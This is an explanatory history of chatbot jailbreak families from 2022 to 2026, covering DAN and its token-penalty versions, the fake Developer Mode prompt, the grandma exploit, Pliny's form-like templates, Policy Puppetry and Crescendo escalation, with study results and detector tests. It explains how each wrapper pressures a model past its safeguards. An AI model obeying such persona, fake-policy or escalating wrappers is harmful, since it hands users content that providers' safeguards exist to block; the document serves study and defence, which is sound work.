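# How the dominant kinds of chatbot jailbreak changed between 2022 and 2026, and why

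## What jailbreaks, families and dominance mean

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce content that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Chatbot users began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at first mostly on Reddit and Discord. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Reddit forum for sharing jailbreaks that drew 12,800 members within six months. The kinds of jailbreak people rely on have changed several times since. Tracing those changes requires understanding what happens when a chatbot refuses, what makes two jailbreaks the same kind, and what makes a kind dominant.

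### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) outlines the usual stages of building one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, which gives it most of its knowledge, including harmful knowledge. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good answers, so that it behaves as an assistant. Often they add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare alternative answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the sort they prefer. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a set of instructions for a crime, the model learns to refuse. Learning to refuse doesn't remove the model's knowledge or abilities, so it could still write those instructions unless the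 developer also removed the relevant material from the training data.

The provider also writes system instructions, a block of text that the model receives before the user's first message. They set the assistant's role and may state what it should not do. The user cannot edit them in an ordinary chat window, but they need not be secret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its own. The model receives system instructions and user messages as one run of text with markers between the parts, so here too it has to be trained to give the provider's part more weight.

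Filters are separate from the chatbot's main model. They are usually smaller models, called classifiers, that read the user's input, the chatbot's output or both, and block what looks forbidden. Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. It deliberately sets them to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It also restricts who has access and monitors use afterwards.

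Users often cannot tell which of these layers produced a refusal. The layers also change at different speeds. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so the model's safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. A provider can update a separate classifier much more often.

### The wrapper and the request

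Suppose a library's chatbot must never give away the ending of a novel, and a reader wants to know who killed the colonel. That question is the request, which the chatbot should refuse. Whatever the reader writes around the question to get it answered is the wrapper. Piet and colleagues call the request the payload and the wrapper the exploit, and treat a malicious prompt as the two joined together. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) also distinguishes them, defining a jailbreak prompt as a general template and treating the forbidden subject separately. Because the two parts can be separated, one person can write a wrapper and thousands of others can paste their own requests into it.

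A universal jailbreak is a wrapper that works for many forbidden requests without rewriting. The number of requests it must unlock is a matter of convention; the research nonprofit FAR.AI requires more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Some jailbreaks have no wrapper that can be separated from the request. In multi-turn escalation, a user moves towards a forbidden answer over several messages that each look acceptable alone, so there may be no single text to copy. Similarly, a long story built to extract one particular scene can't be reused for other requests.

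Researchers usually grade a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when the jailbreak is in use, but they define an answer differently. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) counts any reply on the topic, accurate or not. Shen and colleagues require the reply to answer the question, so general remarks about the subject count as a failure. Collections of "jailbreak prompts" contain many that no longer work, or never did, because people label a prompt by what its writer intended.

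Prompt injection through third-party text is a different attack from jailbreaking. The hostile instructions are in outside material that the model reads during a task, such as a web page. Willison (2024) complains that people keep confusing the two.

### Why safety training fails

The most widely cited explanation comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two causes.

One explanation for why jailbreaks work is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree, but this kind of jailbreak makes them conflict. Suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse and adds strict rules about the form of the reply that leave almost no way to begin a refusal. The model can then stay safe only by breaking rules that look harmless on their own. Once it has started to comply, it is unlikely to switch to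 a refusal, because an abrupt change would make the text less plausible.

Mismatched generalisation is the other cause. Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. If the library's refusal training used only plain English requests, a reader might get the ending by asking in an obscure cipher that the chatbot learned in pretraining. The chatbot can decode the question, but the question doesn't resemble those it was trained to refuse.

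Wei and colleagues tested the idea on three models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 30 methods and 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own safety tests. With no jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests. It answered 22% when told to begin its reply with words that made refusal awkward, but only 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting, so the wording mattered and not just the extra instruction. GPT-4 also answered 34% of requests written in an encoding normally meant for computers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, mostly could not understand. GPT-4's greater ability had created a weakness that the less able model did not have.

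Combinations of methods did best, and one had a 94% success rate on GPT-4. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak in the test, and even refused a harmless control question under those prompts. But at least one other method succeeded against it for each of the 32 requests.

Wei and colleagues concluded from this that scaling up would not fix either problem. Their argument about competing objectives rests on the formula that developers optimise. In the version OpenAI published for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, the training rewards answers that people prefer, penalises drifting from the model as it was before, and also rewards continuing to predict ordinary text well. Safety therefore trades off against the other goals even during safety training. As for mismatched generalisation, a larger model acquires more abilities that safety training has to cover.

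The two causes remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of the commercial models and called their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. Test results have also changed since 2023. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show that a weakness in training doesn't necessarily leave the finished service open to every known attack. They don't refute Wei and colleagues, who wrote about training, because FAR.AI tested safeguards as a whole and used attacks it calls basic.

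### What a family is

A family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same main technique. Persona prompts tell the model to play a character who is not bound by the model's rules. Fiction framing presents the request as part of a story, a game or a remembered scene. A policy-like format makes the text look like configuration, system instructions or a policy file, so that the model treats it as authoritative.

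The word "main" is hard to apply when one message combines several techniques. Suppose the reader in the library sends a message laid out like a settings file. The settings tell the chatbot to play Professor Spoiler, a critic who recognises no rule about endings, and to have him tell a bedtime story in which a detective reads the last chapter aloud. The layout makes it a policy-like prompt, the professor makes it a persona prompt and the bedtime story makes it fiction. One researcher could file it under any of the three and another could count it once under each, so their histories of jailbreaking would differ even though they had read the same messages.

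Real prompts often combine several devices. Shen and colleagues found that one popular group, which they named "Advanced", combined an order to disregard earlier instructions, a claim of special privileges, a false statement about what the model could know, and a demand that it make up an answer if it had none. They grouped prompts by wording rather than by device. They measured how closely the wording of 1,405 prompts matched and used an algorithm to group the near-copies, which produced 131 prompt clusters, only 11 of them with nine prompts or more. A prompt cluster is narrower than a family. Several of the 11 contain variants of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), the best-known persona prompt, so a persona family can be large even when each of its clusters is modest.

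Families also do not match the two causes of failure. Wei and colleagues explain DAN by competing objectives, while the "Advanced" cluster shows that one prompt can combine many separate techniques.

### Four measures of dominance

To call a family dominant is to say that it has the largest share of something. Four things are available to count.

Prompts posted are the output of jailbreak writers. Shen and colleagues gathered theirs from 14 sources, covering December 2022 to December 2023. The cluster they call "Basic", which holds the original DAN and its close variants, was the earliest and the most widely spread, and it stopped spreading after October 2023. Such counts reward tinkering, since a prompt that needs constant repair leaves many versions behind and one that simply works may leave a single post. They also inherit the labels that users chose. When Piet and colleagues went through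 2,674 prompts from this data set that carried the label "jailbreak", they kept only about 900 as universal jailbreaks, and discarded 1,036 early on as role-plays for a single purpose. (They removed duplicates only by source and date, which is probably why their total exceeds 1,405.)

On JailbreakChat, a 2023 website that collected universal jailbreaks, users voted prompts up or down, and on 9 June 2023 a prompt called "Dev Mode v2" ranked first. Running totals favour older prompts, which have had more time to collect votes. Piet and colleagues allowed for this when they used the site's archived pages to simulate ten months of jailbreak use, from late February to late December 2023. Half of the simulated users were novices, who picked prompt *i* with a probability proportional to its net votes, *v*ᵢ. The other half were experienced users, who followed the rate at which votes were arriving,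 d*v*ᵢ/d*t*. The leading prompt changed as 2023 went on. Because the simulation infers use from votes, which record approval, it is not evidence of what anyone typed.

Data on observed use come from logs of real conversations. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to record the chats. They then looked for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts among about a million conversations. Narotica, a prompt for erotic writing judging by its name, came first with 3,903 uses, and DAN had 2,337. But 531 people used DAN and only 211 used Narotica, or about 4 uses per person compared with 18. Even within one data set, then, which jailbreak was dominant depends on whether one counts messages or people. The service needed no login, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warns that its users do not represent ChatGPT's users in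 general and may include people especially keen to test the limits on explicit content.

Public attention, in news coverage or searches, is the loosest of the four and has perhaps shaped the popular history most. It can continue for years after a jailbreak falls out of use. In November 2026, Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaks, *Explained*, still gave DAN as its first example, three years after DAN's main cluster had stopped spreading in Shen and colleagues' data.

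June 2023 falls within the period of all these records except the last. "Dev Mode v2" ranked first by votes early in the month. The other sources give totals for a year or so, not for June alone. Over their whole periods, DAN appears to have spread most widely and had the most users, while Narotica appears to have been used the most times. In a single month, four different families could each be dominant on a different measure. For example, forty people might each post a new policy-like prompt while an old persona prompt still heads the all-time vote list, two hundred regulars paste the same piece of fiction several thousand times, and newspapers write about a multi-turn attack that a company has just disclosed.

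### The usual chronology and four explanations

The usual history begins with long persona prompts such as DAN in the winter of 2022–23. Next comes fiction, typified by the "grandma exploit", which poses a request as a bedtime story that a relative used to tell. Policy-like formats and multi-turn escalation follow in 2024 and 2025, and then attacks on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These later attacks often mix several techniques. The stages overlap, though: iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026 Zico Kolter, co-founder of the security company Gray Swan, was warning of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Such passages are similar to the policy-like formats that the usual history places a year or two earlier.

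One explanation of the sequence is hardening, in which providers made each family stop working and users moved to whatever still did. A product explanation is that message limits, longer inputs and new features determined which kinds of jailbreak were practical to write and paste. A social explanation is that the main cause was communities and publicity, which made some prompts famous and, through that exposure, ineffective. The sceptical view is that the old families never went away, and that the change was mostly in which ones people noticed.

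## Persona prompts and fiction, December 2022 to the end of 2023

People had been jailbreaking ChatGPT for two weeks before DAN appeared, although histories usually start with DAN. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post that collected early examples, lists several methods that users had found by that evening. Many of the first jailbreaks were small pieces of fiction. The technology site Gizmodo reported that one popular approach was to cast ChatGPT in a play as an AI that would answer anything. On 4 December Willison described a game on his weblog in which the player first got ChatGPT to refuse to suggest crimes and then tried to persuade it to comply. One of his tips was to ask on behalf of the evil characters in a novel. Vice later described another early method, in which ChatGPT played a superintelligent AI advising a villain.

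Other users skipped the story and told ChatGPT to switch to an unsafe mode. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a survey written less than a week after the release, records that this worked on 4 December. A few days later ChatGPT was replying that it had no mode except its default one, although the survey lists the trick as only partly patched. The two best-known jailbreaks of 2023, DAN and Developer Mode, elaborated on the ideas of a fictional role and a special mode.

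### DAN and its versions

A 22-year-old college student with the Reddit name walkerspider wrote DAN. He gave The Washington Post only his first name, Walker (*Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN*, 2023). He had seen people on a Reddit forum make ChatGPT act like a computer terminal or discuss politics in the voice of a teenage "mean girl", and he wanted to see whether he could get round its restrictions too. His prompt told ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, an AI that had broken free of its rules. He posted it in December 2022 under the title "DAN is my new friend", and it rose to the top of the forum.

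Accounts differ on who wrote the first DAN prompt. *ChatGPT DAN*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, credits another user, Seabout, with the first guide on 15 December. But the screenshot it shows is titled "The Human version of DAN", which sounds like a variation on an existing prompt. The games site Kotaku credits walkerspider and shows a screenshot in which DAN gives the date as 14 December 2022. That date is poor evidence by itself, because the prompt told DAN to claim knowledge that ChatGPT lacked. Still, an invented date would be unlikely to fall within a day of Know Your Meme's, so walkerspider had probably written the prompt by 14 December.

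Besides naming a character, the original prompt ruled out in advance any reply saying that DAN could not do something, which left ChatGPT with less room to refuse. It gave the user a short command to type whenever ChatGPT slipped out of the role. It also called for two answers to each question, one from ordinary ChatGPT and one from DAN. The contemporary accounts don't include Walker's reason for choosing this format. It made the contrast between the answers easy to see, and it may also have helped the jailbreak, because ChatGPT could put its refusal in the first answer and still follow the instruction to write a second. The "human" version called for only DAN's answer.

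Within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked. Even as DAN, ChatGPT refused certain questions, including some about covid-19, and reminders to stay in character made no difference. A user called AfSchool posted DAN 2.0 on 16 December to fix problems with the original. The maker of DAN 2.5 and others noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character, perhaps because those words often appear in refusals. DAN 3.0 followed on 9 January 2023.

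DAN 5.0, which the user SessionGloomy posted on 4 February, made larger changes. By then, Walker told The Washington Post, asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough. The newer wording told it to immerse itself in the role of another AI model. SessionGloomy also gave ChatGPT 35 points, which the prompt called tokens, and took away four each time it refused. The prompt said ChatGPT would cease to exist if it ran out, but users could not shut the model down. In one exchange that Know Your Meme reproduces, the user deducted the points by typing that DAN was down to 31.

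The new version added the penalty to keep ChatGPT from returning to its usual refusals, because a reminder alone had stopped working. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that such models look for the most probable next word. The most likely continuation of a threat is a reply from someone who takes it seriously, so ChatGPT could write a frightened, obedient answer without being afraid.

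SessionGloomy and many other users reported that this worked. Pirate Wires' *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* called the results mixed and doubted that some of the celebrated answers broke OpenAI's rules. In one of these answers, DAN named North Korea as the most inefficiently managed country. When Vice tried a DAN prompt, ChatGPT took on the role but refused to say the worst word it knew, explaining that it wouldn't be excessively harmful "even as DAN".

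On 7 February, three days after DAN 5.0, Reddit users posted DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM, for "Simple DAN". Others renamed the character, using names such as PACO or Based. Some users had begun to wonder whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise the word "DAN", which may explain the new names.

Not every version was a repair. In *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, SessionGloomy told Pero that he made a version called DAN Heavy because jailbreaking had gone quiet and he wanted to join DAN's creators. Its prompt banned a list of stock phrases that ChatGPT used when refusing. DAN Heavy would also play a Russian hacker and write what looked like malicious software, but the code was nonsense.

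OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to The Washington Post or Vice. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week, but users had to infer particular fixes from prompts that stopped working. Because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, some of the failures that led users to write new versions of DAN may have been due to chance.

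### Developer Mode and the large clusters

The first Developer Mode prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection dates from 8 February 2023, the day after DAN 6.0. DAN is a separate character, while Developer Mode is supposedly a hidden setting of ChatGPT itself. The prompt falsely claims that OpenAI introduced the setting in mid-2022 to test for biases. It adds that ChatGPT has probably not heard of the setting because its knowledge stops in 2021. In December ChatGPT had learned to reply that it had no other mode, and the false history offered a reason to disregard that reply. Shen and colleagues class the remark about ChatGPT's knowledge as deception, and the claim that ChatGPT is running in Developer Mode as privilege escalation, a computer security term for gaining rights that nobody granted.

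Their collection lets researchers compare such prompts using more than anecdotes. They gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Relying mainly on labels from users and websites, they identified 1,405 jailbreaks, about 9% of the total. As a check, three people independently classified 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly.

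The researchers formed the 131 prompt clusters using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked any two jailbreaks whose similarity score passed 0.5. The small clusters typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 clusters with nine or more prompts averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once.

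Seven of the 11 large clusters matter most for the history of personas and fiction. Lengths are in tokens (words or pieces of words), and all dates are in 2023.

| Cluster | Main device | Average length | Accounts | First seen | Last seen |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Basic | The DAN character | 426 | 39 | 8 January | 11 October |
| Opposite | Two roles that contradict each other | 454 | 14 | 8 January | 20 August |
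| Advanced | Developer Mode, with several other devices | 934 | 40 | 8 February | 15 November |
| Virtualization | A simulated world or machine | 850 | 7 | 28 February | 7 May |
| Fictional | Invented characters and settings, judging by its keywords | 647 | 16 | 9 March | 29 November |
| Narrative | Answers in the form of a narrative | 1,050 | 24 | 28 May | 18 December |
| Exception | A claim that the usual ethics do not apply | 588 | 32 | 16 August | 17 December |

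The first-seen dates show when a cluster entered the collection, which can be well after someone invented the jailbreak. DAN first appears on 8 January, more than three weeks after Walker's post, probably because on r/ChatGPT, the largest of the three forums, Shen and colleagues collected only posts labelled "Jailbreak", the earliest of which dates from February. For DAN's first month, press accounts and Know Your Meme are better evidence.

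Almost as many accounts posted prompts from the Basic cluster as from Advanced, but the Advanced prompts were more than twice as long, largely because they combined Developer Mode with the other devices described in the previous section. A Basic prompt mostly repeats the claim that DAN need not follow the rules. The most typical one also includes a harsher form of DAN 5.0's penalty, in which DAN starts with 10 points and loses five per refusal, so two refusals end the game. DAN gains five points for each answer in character. The prompt also tells DAN to "simulate" using the internet, where Walker's prompt used the word "pretend". Fixes from the numbered versions had evidently spread to commonly used prompts.

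Both kinds could be effective. Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each large cluster and tried them on 390 forbidden questions. An early version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because many concerned matters such as legal or financial advice. With a jailbreak, it answered 69% on average. The jailbreaks made far more difference on questions about illegal activity, raising the rate from 5% to 52%. The best Advanced prompt succeeded 99% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

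Prompts in the Opposite cluster use the two-answer format with one role that gives ChatGPT's normal response and another that always opposes it. An automated test rated over 13% of the answers as toxic, compared with 0.01% for Basic, which suggests that a character built to contradict a polite answer also tends to be abusive. Virtualization prompts first ask ChatGPT to act as a simulated machine or world, then put the other instructions inside it. This cluster was the smallest of the seven by number of accounts, and it disappeared after 68 days.

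Narrative and Exception prompts appeared last, and only on FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website. By the autumn, such websites supplied most new jailbreaks. An Exception prompt claims that the conversation is exempt from the AI's usual ethical rules. Some of these prompts suited only one purpose. ChatGPT wrote political campaign emails when asked without a jailbreak, but when the researchers added one of these prompts to the request, it declined because its character existed only for sexual role-play.

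The last new prompt in the Basic cluster appeared in October 2023, a month before OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 that resisted most of the prompts in the study. Shen and colleagues suggest that repeated patching ended the cluster, but they cannot rule out that people simply lost interest in rewriting its prompts.

### How fast the popular prompts changed

Posting dates don't show which prompts people chose to use. Piet and colleagues tried to estimate this from the votes on Jailbreak Chat. Alex Albert, a computer science student, started the site in early 2023 to collect prompts from Reddit and elsewhere, along with his own, according to Metz (2023), *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*.

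Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site's data, from 26 February to 27 December 2023, and kept 76 universal jailbreaks. For each day they drew ten at random, using the simulated novices and experienced users described earlier. This produced about 3,000 examples. They added about 900 examples from Shen and colleagues' collection that they had checked by hand, bringing the total to 3,900. They also added a harmful request to each wrapper that lacked a request. The finished dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, also contains 19,650 harmless messages from the WildChat logs.

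The researchers plotted the daily shares of five representative prompts from the site. Different prompts dominated the samples at different times over the ten months. Those shares are simulated from votes, not observed in use. The method also treats the day a prompt drew the most net votes as the day it first appeared, so the simulation leaves out any time the prompt existed before then. Shen and colleagues found that Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, by which time it listed 79 prompts. If they are right, many of the later changes in the plot reflect shifts in votes among existing prompts.

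Piet and colleagues also used the dataset to test how quickly a filter becomes outdated as jailbreaks change. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later, which is serious for a provider with many users. Still, the detector caught more than 94% of the jailbreaks in December without having seen any written after March, so the later wrappers must have had much in common with the earlier ones.

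Even when retrained every week, the detector caught only 10% to 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods absent from the dataset. By comparison, the human-written prompts of 2023 changed slowly. The 5.5% is not an estimate of what any real service missed, because about three quarters of the jailbreaks are simulated draws from the same 76 wrappers.

### The grandma exploit

In April 2023, screenshots spread of a jailbreak that didn't mention rules or special modes. A user of Clyde, a chatbot that Discord had built on OpenAI's technology, asked it to play a late grandmother who used to talk about her dangerous factory work at bedtime. Clyde obliged and included the forbidden instructions in the story. That October, a user of Microsoft's Bing Chat made a similar appeal by pasting a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs, into a photograph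 of a locket and calling it a keepsake from a dead grandmother. Bing Chat read out the text. Both were individual successes that people posted because they were funny, and they are weak evidence of how often the trick worked.

The grandmother is also a persona, but unlike DAN, she doesn't reject the rules. In the library example from the previous section, a DAN-style reader would tell the chatbot to become a critic who ignores the ban on giving away endings. This makes it obvious that a forbidden request is coming, and a developer could train a model to notice the talk of rules and refusals. Another reader might write that her late grandfather used to read her the last chapter at bedtime, and ask to hear it once more in his voice. Her message gives no sign that she objects to the library's rules, it makes a refusal seem unkind, and the natural way to continue it is with a comforting story.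 Ceze's explanation of the token threat also applies here, with affection in place of fear.

Both kinds of prompt set safety against the model's other aims, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. The sentimental story may also benefit from what they call mismatched generalisation, if safety training contained many blunt requests and few from people grieving a grandparent, but no one outside the companies can check whether it did.

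Albert's experience gives some support to the idea that an innocent role could work where a wicked one failed. In April 2023 Metz reported that a prompt casting ChatGPT as an evil confidant worked on the chatbot's original model but only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4. A Jailbreak Chat user had told Albert about a prompt that did work on GPT-4, which gave the model the ordinary job of a translator. The translator prompt's success is one user's report, and the two prompts also differed in other ways.

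The grandma exploit is hard to find in the prompts Shen and colleagues collected, where none of the 11 large clusters has a word for grandmother among its ten leading keywords. Their clustering may have missed it, because a short story that each user retells in new words produces few near-copies. People also had less reason to share it as text, since anyone who had heard the joke could make up a version, while a 900-token Developer Mode prompt had to be copied and pasted.

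### Whether fiction replaced personas

Users combined personas and fiction from the first week, so the history is not a simple sequence from one to the other. They were asking ChatGPT to act in plays and help with novels before Walker posted DAN, and the play that Gizmodo describes cast it as an unrestricted AI, which is a persona inside a fiction. DAN is also an invented character. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks in their collection resemble ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which ask ChatGPT to play a character. This resemblance makes it hard to filter out the jailbreaks without also blocking ordinary prompts, and hard to separate persona jailbreaks from fictional ones.

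Some evidence suggests that the proportions changed later. The Opposite cluster gained its last new prompt in August, Basic in October and Advanced in November. Only three of the 11 large clusters still had new prompts in December, including Narrative and Exception. But the collection ended that month, and those two clusters come from a single website. They were also role-plays, so their growth doesn't show that users had given up on characters.

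JailbreaksOverTime cannot settle the question, because Piet and colleagues kept only universal jailbreaks. Early on, they removed 1,036 single-purpose role-plays, which were 39% of the prompts they had taken from Shen and colleagues' data. All of these role-plays came from FlowGPT, and many were long stories meant to get explicit content from weakly protected models. The growth on that site in the second half of 2023 was probably in single-purpose fiction, written by people who wanted the story itself. Writing such fiction is a different activity from writing a reusable DAN prompt, but a count of posted prompts includes both.

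## Policy-like formats and multi-turn escalation, 2024 to 2025

The best-known jailbreaks of 2023 were mostly prose about a character, a special mode or a story. Over the next two years, researchers and journalists turned to policy-like formats, which use labelled fields instead of a scene, and multi-turn escalation, which has no set text. Microsoft's researchers published the best-known account of escalation in April 2024, although histories usually list the templates first. The most famous template appeared a month later, and the policy format did not get its name until 2025.

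### Pliny's templates

OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 p.m., the pseudonymous user Pliny the Liberator posted a jailbreak for it on X. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* gives both times and calls the user by a less familiar name, Pliny the Prompter.

The prompt was short and resembled a form, with labelled fields, a slot for the user's question and detailed rules for the layout of the reply. Like Walker's original DAN prompt, it divided the reply into two parts. Its strict format rules make it an example of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives.

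Anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT without understanding it. VentureBeat reports that this worked until OpenAI patched it, but does not date the patch. Pliny disputed that such patches held, saying that when people reported a prompt had stopped working, a few retries or a couple of changed words would get it working again. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI made the prompt fail most of the time, since a single attempt would usually fail but one of several might work.

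On 29 May Pliny released "Godmode", a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT with preset instructions that other people can use. The jailbreak was built in, so users didn't have to paste a prompt. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*, OpenAI removed it from the ChatGPT website within a few hours, after the announcement had spread on X and the news site Futurism had covered it. OpenAI could remove Godmode quickly because it was a single item on the company's own site, whereas it had no such control over copies of a text prompt.

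Pliny also ran a Discord group where jailbreakers pooled their methods. VentureBeat dates the group to May 2023, but Pliny said in the same interview that the jailbreaking had begun about nine months earlier, and that the group's first members had seen those early jailbreaks. The interview took place after GPT-4o's release, so the jailbreaking would have begun in August 2023 at the earliest. One of the dates must be wrong, but on either one Pliny had been jailbreaking models for months before the GPT-4o prompt, and may well have used structured templates earlier.

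It is unclear how widely ordinary users adopted such templates. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted jailbreak tactics from real users' chats and found formatting tricks among the most common, alongside tricks of style, genre and context. This shows that users were already manipulating format by mid-2024, but "formatting" is a broad category, and the finding doesn't show that many of them were imitating settings files. Users also tried a wider range of tactics than the published collections of jailbreak templates contained, including DAN, and combined more tactics per message than several automated attack methods did.

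### Policy Puppetry

HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems, gave the policy-like format its best-known name, "Policy Puppetry". Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025) used the term on 24 April 2025. Five days later, Sestito's *Universal Bypass Discovery* (2025), published on HiddenLayer's website, called the same technique "Prompt Puppetry".

The prompts imitate policy files in formats such as XML, INI or JSON, which programmers use to store settings and other structured data. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* reports HiddenLayer's explanation that a model may follow the text over its real instructions and safety training if it interprets the text as policy. Attackers can then add sections that control the form of the answer or cancel particular instructions. HiddenLayer said the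 text did not have to follow the rules of any policy language, which suggests a general resemblance was enough.

Sestito describes the technique as a combination of role-play and policy formatting. It therefore kept role-play, the main device of the 2023 persona prompts, and added a new format. Someone sorting prompts by device could reasonably put it in either family.

HiddenLayer claimed a very wide range. Sestito lists models from eight developers:

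- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1
- Google's Gemini 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5
- Microsoft's Copilot
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7
- Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4 families
- DeepSeek's V3 and R1
- Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B
- Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B

Sestito called it the first universal technique to work on nearly all leading models since developers began training them to rank instructions by source. "Universal" here mainly means that the technique works on many models, not that one prompt unlocks many forbidden requests. SecurityWeek wrote "all" instead of "nearly all" in its headline, but added in the article that some models needed minor adjustments to the prompt.

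Neither article gives a success rate. HiddenLayer got the technique to work on every model it listed, but a prompt that succeeds once in twenty tries is a much smaller problem than one that succeeds every time. HiddenLayer also had a commercial reason to present the weakness as universal and hard to fix. Sestito argued that further safety training would suppress one trick only for another to appear, that removing the relevant material from the training data was impractical, and that customers therefore needed outside monitoring such as HiddenLayer's own product. The case against relying on training alone is reasonable, but providers can also put filters around their models, as Microsoft had described doing a year before.

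Later researchers adopted Policy Puppetry as a standard test, but they did not always independently confirm earlier claims about it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites HiddenLayer for the claim that it works on all major models. The paper tested Policy Puppetry and DAN against two openly available models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, each of which had a second "honest" persona trained to review its answers. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the reviewer never wrongly passed a harmful answer. An automated tool that attacked the reviewer directly succeeded after four attempts on average, mostly with an old-fashioned hypnosis role-play.

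### Why official-looking text can gain authority

A model receives the provider's instructions and the user's messages as one text, separated only by markers. Suppose a reader sends the library's chatbot a block of text that looks like the library's own configuration, with an entry stating that endings are no longer secret. The markers show that the entry is only a reader's claim, but the chatbot may treat it as a rule from the library if it goes by the text's style instead.

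Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely heavily on style to judge who wrote a passage. They built probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity which role it attributes a passage to. Text that imitated a trusted role produced much the same internal pattern as text that really came from that role, however it was labelled. The researchers then inserted fake reasoning, written to resemble the model's own, into users' prompts and the output of software tools. The attack succeeded 60% of the time on leading models, which almost never complied without it. The degree of confusion measured before the model began its answer also predicted whether an attack would work, which makes the explanation more convincing than one fitted to the results afterwards.

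Their main test used forged reasoning, not forged settings files, so applying the result to Policy Puppetry is an inference, though a natural one. Developers' genuine instructions often use tags and labelled fields, and a model could easily learn to associate that format with authority. But HiddenLayer's prompts also contained role-play and strict rules about the answer, either of which might have worked without the format. Sending the same prompt as plain prose would help separate the effects, but Sestito reports no such comparison.

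### Crescendo

Microsoft described a different approach, an attack it named Crescendo, in a security blog post. The post's original web address, included in a repost by the technology distributor Dicker Data, contains the date 11 April 2024. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), a paper by three Microsoft employees, gives the full results.

A Crescendo conversation opens with a general, harmless question related to the user's real aim. Each later message builds on the chatbot's last reply and asks for slightly more. In the library, a reader might discuss how detective novels create suspicion, move on to the quarrels in the colonel's household, and eventually ask the chatbot to finish the analysis it has been writing. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small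 request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Language models tend to continue established patterns and give weight to recent text, especially their own, so the approach could work without a model feeling any pressure to be consistent.

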